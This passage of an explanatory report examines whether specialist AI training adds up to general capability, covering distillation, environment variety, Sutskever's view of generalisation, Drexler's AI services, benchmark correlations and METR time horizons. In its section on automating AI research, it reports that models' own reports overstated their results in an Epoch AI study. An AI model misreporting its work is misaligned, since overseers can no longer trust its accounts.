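The alternative is distillation, in which the specialists write answers and a single model learns from them through supervised fine-tuning. This avoids conflicts between separately trained parameters, and the developer can discard wrong answers first. The student may still miss part of what the specialist learned. Hou and colleagues measured this when they trained the original Qwen2.5-7B on solutions from the version that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics:

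| Test | Original model | Specialist | Student, one solution per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 63.6% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 23.3% | 50.1% | 58.0% |
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 10.9% | 42.9% | 33.8% |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 9.2% | 45.7% | 19.4% |

The student matched the specialist in mathematics and beat it at planning, but improved less than a third as much on MMLU-Pro. Some of the improvement there probably came from learning to answer in the required format, since the original model scored no better than guessing among ten options. Even so, a developer who checked only the mathematics score would have missed the student's shortfall on MMLU-Pro.

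Two changes helped the student. The first was training on more solutions per problem, which gave it rarer methods to learn from. The specialist used a few methods very often and many others only occasionally, so a small sample of its solutions missed many of the rare ones. The second was adding solutions from another teacher, the larger Qwen3-14B. With one solution per problem, the best mixture was 70% from the specialist and 30% from Qwen3-14B. Training only on Qwen3-14B's solutions gave worse results outside mathematics than training only on the specialist's, probably because the specialist had started as the same model as the student and still wrote much like it.

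## Can narrow strengths add up to a system that is capable at any goal?

A developer who combines specialist models in mathematics, code and conversation gets a model that is good at those three things. General capability is stronger, because it requires the system to do well at goals that people choose after training and for which nobody prepared examples or automatic checks. The system may read documentation, run experiments or write its own tools to reach such a goal, as a capable person would.

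A high average score on known tasks doesn't guarantee that a system is capable at any goal. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model solved 99.9% of new, randomly scrambled puzzles. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are more than ten trillion arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a puzzle one move from solved, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a puzzle that was already solved.

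Random scrambling almost never produces an easy puzzle. Only about one arrangement in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random puzzles would most likely include none. For the same reason, a test made of random puzzles would not reveal the failure.

No person is capable at every goal from the start either. People lack most of the knowledge that most jobs require and learn it when they need it. General capability therefore has to include what a system can learn in a reasonable time, as well as what it can already do.

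### The cost of covering rare tasks

If every gain needs its own data, developers will never collect data for most of the rare tasks. Suppose there are a million kinds of task, and that the second most common comes up half as often as the most common, the third most common a third as often, and so on. Training on the 1,000 most common kinds would cover 52% of requests. Training on 10,000 would cover 68%, and training on 100,000 would cover 84%. The other 16% of requests would be spread over 900,000 kinds of task.

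If a small dataset is enough to make a model capable in one narrow domain, covering many domains may be cheap. Freire and colleagues paid about $125 for each of their three sets of generated coding exercises. At that price, a million sets would cost $125 million, which a large AI company could afford. However, most of the gains were modest, and the exercises came from a model that already knew the subject.

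Easy-to-get data also doesn't help with a task that nobody foresaw, unless the system can identify what it lacks and prepare for the task on its own. There are at least four views on whether and how AI will overcome this problem.

### Generality from many environments

Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, expects models to become general by training on varied environments. An environment is a task that a model can practise on, with a way to score the result. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares reinforcement learning (RL) today with language models before GPT-3. The best results then came from pretraining a model on general text and fine-tuning it for each task. GPT-3 was trained on far more text and could often do a new task after a few examples in the prompt.

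Gwern, an essayist who writes about AI, explains why varied text might have this effect. Internet text contains a huge number of different, difficult prediction problems, and a model that can learn a new task from its context will predict such text better. GPT-3 learned to do this without being designed to.

Barnett and colleagues argue that skills learned through reinforcement learning break down outside the situations a model practised on because the training uses too few kinds of problem. They think changing this would take on the order of 10,000 years' worth of tasks, measured by how long a person would need to do them. Their estimate starts from DeepSeek-R1, which trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person about six years of non-stop work. The model's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ operations. Scaling this up 1,000 times,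 to roughly what leading developers used for pretraining in 2025, would require about 6,000 years' worth of tasks if the number of attempts and passes per task stayed the same.

They propose getting many of these tasks from existing software. In "replication training", a model receives a detailed specification and has to write a program that behaves exactly like the original. Scoring is simple because the two programs either behave the same or don't. Some of the tasks would take people months to complete.

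Some evidence suggests that variety helps. For example, Raoof and colleagues got large gains on medical and financial tests from varied agent trajectories. Models also still have plenty to learn from copying software. The best score on MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild real programs from scratch, was 56%, according to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

But thousands of software projects are much less varied than the text GPT-3 learned from, which covers almost everything people write about. Barnett and colleagues accept this limit and doubt that replication training will be enough to automate all work. They expect that excellent AI programmers may still be poor at management or at planning outside software.

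### The need for targeted data as a warning sign

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company SSI, thinks the constant need for new environments points to a basic weakness. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

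He also suspects that developers unintentionally build environments that resemble the tests they want models to do well on. Together with poor generalisation, this would explain why a model can do well on very hard tests but fail at ordinary work. For example, a model may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

Evolution may have prepared people to learn some things quickly. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have had much effect. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning. Codex needed far more code than any student reads, which fits this view.

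One reply is that pretraining already gives a model something like the second student's talent. Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved a model at competition mathematics with only 1,000 worked solutions, which looks more like 100 hours of practice than 10,000. But that model had already trained on a huge amount of text, and Patel suggests that pretraining may itself supply the 10,000 hours. Sutskever points out that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of that data and knows much less, yet understands what they know more deeply.

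Another reply is that developers may not need better generalisation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests there may be no limit in principle to how many tasks they can include in training. If skills don't carry over to other tasks, though, progress will depend on developers continuing to pay for each improvement. This reply is more convincing for common tasks than for unforeseen ones.

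Sutskever's goal is a system that can learn any job, like a very able teenager starting work, rather than one that already knows every job. Patel adds that copies of such a system could learn different jobs at the same time and pool what they learned. Narrow strengths would then add up directly. Current methods for combining specialist models lose too much of what each one learned for this to work well.

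### Coding as the skill that leads to the others

A third view is that AI only has to become good enough at coding. Programs are useful in almost every field, and a model that can't do a task directly can sometimes write a program that does it. The agents that wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck are a small example. AI research also consists largely of programming and running experiments, so coding agents could help build systems with abilities the agents themselves lack.

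OpenAI is working towards the second of these possibilities, though it doesn't claim that coding alone will produce general capability. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

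The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, an evaluation organisation that had unusually deep access to Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main conclusions were that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

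Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power. If each normally contributes half, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress while computing power grows at its usual rate. Cotra estimates a speedup of 2 to 3 times, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

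Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally, and progress on methods grows with the square root of the researchers' work. Improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much work. She raises her estimate to about 10 times because new ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

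Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence allowed more than one interpretation. The published measure of progress is Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores, so a faster rise doesn't show that models are getting better at goals no benchmark covers.

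The second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, found that coding agents still perform unevenly even within AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models.

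Inventing new methods seems to be harder still. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' reports overstated the results.

This doesn't contradict METR's findings, because agents can save researchers a lot of time without having the important ideas. But it shows that those models' coding skill was not enough to replace the researchers. Faster AI research also wouldn't remove the need for data about nursing or management. For coding to lead to general capability, automated researchers would have to collect such data themselves or discover a way of learning that needs much less of it, which Sutskever thinks is missing.

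### Many services instead of one general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that no single system has to be generally capable. He imagines a growing collection of AI services, each doing a limited kind of task, such as translation or engineering design. One service develops new ones. When someone has a new goal, that service works out what they want, suggests designs, builds and tests a system, and improves it after feedback.

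The argument assumes that advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks. AI research consists of human tasks, so AI will automate that too, including the work of building new services. A talk by Drexler (2019), *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, states the conclusion as "Automated service development is general intelligence".

Drexler separates learning from competence. A perfectly general learning system still can't do a particular job until it has had the time and information to learn it, while a translation service can be extremely good without learning anything while people use it. So the system that learns and the system that does the work can be different. Using separate services would also avoid forgetting, because training one would leave the others unchanged.

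The service that builds other services has to handle goals nobody foresaw. It must understand an unfamiliar request, find or create suitable data and recognise a good result. These abilities may require the generality that the design was meant to avoid. Drexler expected fundamental innovations, and the definition of new tasks for AI research, to depend on human insight for some time.

Goals that cut across several fields are another problem. Drexler answers that coordinating other services can itself be a service. But Epoch AI notes that developers have so far mostly preferred models meant to do everything, although some successful specialised models remain.

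### Do benchmark scores share a common factor?

Models that do well on one benchmark largely do well on others too, as we would expect if one underlying ability mattered for every task. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

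Researchers often look for a common factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with each other, this first component accounts for

(1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

of the variation. With four benchmarks, that is 92.5% when r is 0.9 and 25% when r is zero. In Epoch AI's much larger set of benchmarks, the first component accounts for about half of the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight.

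The common factor may have become weaker. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. In tests of people, it typically accounts for 40% to 60%. But only four models in the last group had complete data. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. Krakauer warns that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

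Epoch AI describes two worlds that would each produce a common factor. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. For example, even if skill at law and skill at chess are unrelated, if developers improve both every year, older models will be worse at both, and the two scores will be closely correlated across models.

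The common factor therefore can't settle the disagreement between Mechanize and Sutskever, because we would expect to see it whether varied training produces generality or developers train for each skill separately. Comparing only models released at about the same time would remove some of the effect of general progress, but leading developers could still be working harder than the others on every skill.

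In the remaining variation, Epoch AI found a second component on which Claude models score high and OpenAI models score low. It gives positive weight to agentic tasks and negative weight to vision and very advanced mathematics. This fits Anthropic's focus on agents that write software, and suggests that the extra work on agents didn't carry over to everything else. But the component is only borderline significant, so Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence for the contingent world.

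People also choose benchmarks partly based on what models can do. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a common change in how people measure models could therefore look like a change in ability. Krakauer also discusses an older objection by the researcher François Chollet, that with enough training data, developers can make a model skilled at a test. A model could then score highly on every benchmark without being any better at other tasks.

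### How uneven are current models?

METR's time horizons allow a comparison between fields. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. For a task of length t and a model with horizon h, the basic formula is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t))),

where β, typically about 0.6, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would complete 77% of 25-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks. According to the formula, its success rate would reach 99% only for tasks of about 30 seconds. A long horizon is therefore a long way from reliability.

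METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this idea to nine benchmarks and, by a different method, to Tesla's self-driving system:

| Kind of task | Horizon in early 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
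| Driving | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

Models were thus about two years further behind at using a computer than at writing software, but were improving at a similar speed. Part of this gap may have had a simple cause, since inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures that one benchmark's developers examined.

These results show that models were very uneven, but not why. Separate skills would produce such gaps, and so would a single general ability held back by poor tools or too little practice with screens. The similar rates of improvement don't distinguish between these explanations, because either a shared ability or equal effort in each field could cause them. METR also had almost no data on the skills needed for management and nursing. Benchmark tasks are usually easy to score, so reinforcement learning can improve performance on them more easily than on most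 work.

Differences in time horizon are also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

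Since then, models have improved greatly on tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of these tasks. The horizon on METR's mostly software-based tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The same METR study included tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and they graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Designing a good evaluation is close to the definition of general capability, because the goal is open-ended and no program can check the answer.

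This is evidence against the idea that existing training in code and mathematics is enough to produce good judgement. It is weaker evidence against Mechanize, which argues that current training isn't varied enough. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so judgement may only be lagging behind.

Models also do worse on ordinary work inside AI companies than their benchmark scores predict. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate the length of tasks that leading models should complete 80% of the time. The estimate was 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This fits Sutskever's suspicion that models do better on tests than at real work.

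A model can fall short at a company because it lacks background knowledge that the benchmark tasks don't require, not only because it generalises poorly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that time horizons are closer to what a new employee or an outside contractor could do. An experienced employee knows the project and would finish many of the same tasks faster.

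### Easy questions and new fields

General capability should include tasks that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, each based on one that some model had gotten wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, their average fell to 86%.

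Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. The low reliability supports Sutskever's view that a model's skill can be brittle. But Mechanize could reply that the models need more varied practice with images, and supporters of services could give the job to a separate vision system. The high scores on a single try are equally ambiguous, because better generalisation or training on similar questions could have produced them.

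Success in a new field would be better evidence of general capability. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes general-purpose models that designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. Scientists usually use specialised biology models to design proteins. For each of the five targets, laboratory tests showed evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to the target as intended. About 11% of the designs worked, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

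This result supports the idea that coding and reasoning are useful far outside software. Specialised models helped supply the protein sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the result also illustrates the cooperation between services that Drexler describes. We would need to know how much biology was in GPT-6.2's training data to tell whether the skill came from general ability or from preparation in biology. Protein design was also a known goal with a laboratory test for success, so this result doesn't meet the full definition of general capability.

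### What kind of test could decide?

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they could not have trained on. If the scores still followed the common factor, that would be evidence for a deep general ability. But outsiders don't know what the training data contains, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. A good test can also quickly become useless. When Epoch AI repeated its research task with two newer models, the models could already recall the human method they were supposed to invent.

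A developer could run a better experiment because it controls the training. It could invent a field, such as a complicated game or a new branch of engineering in a simulated world, and leave it out of the training data. It would then train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of environment, for the same total amount of practice. Finally, it would measure how much data each copy needed to become good at the invented field.

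Mechanize's prediction would look right if the amount fell sharply as the number of environments grew, while little change would support Sutskever's claim that the way models learn is at fault. To test the other two views, the developer could give a strong coding agent the same unfamiliar goal and let it write tools, collect data and train a specialist model. The developer would then check whether the agent could produce a working system without a person choosing the data or judging the result.
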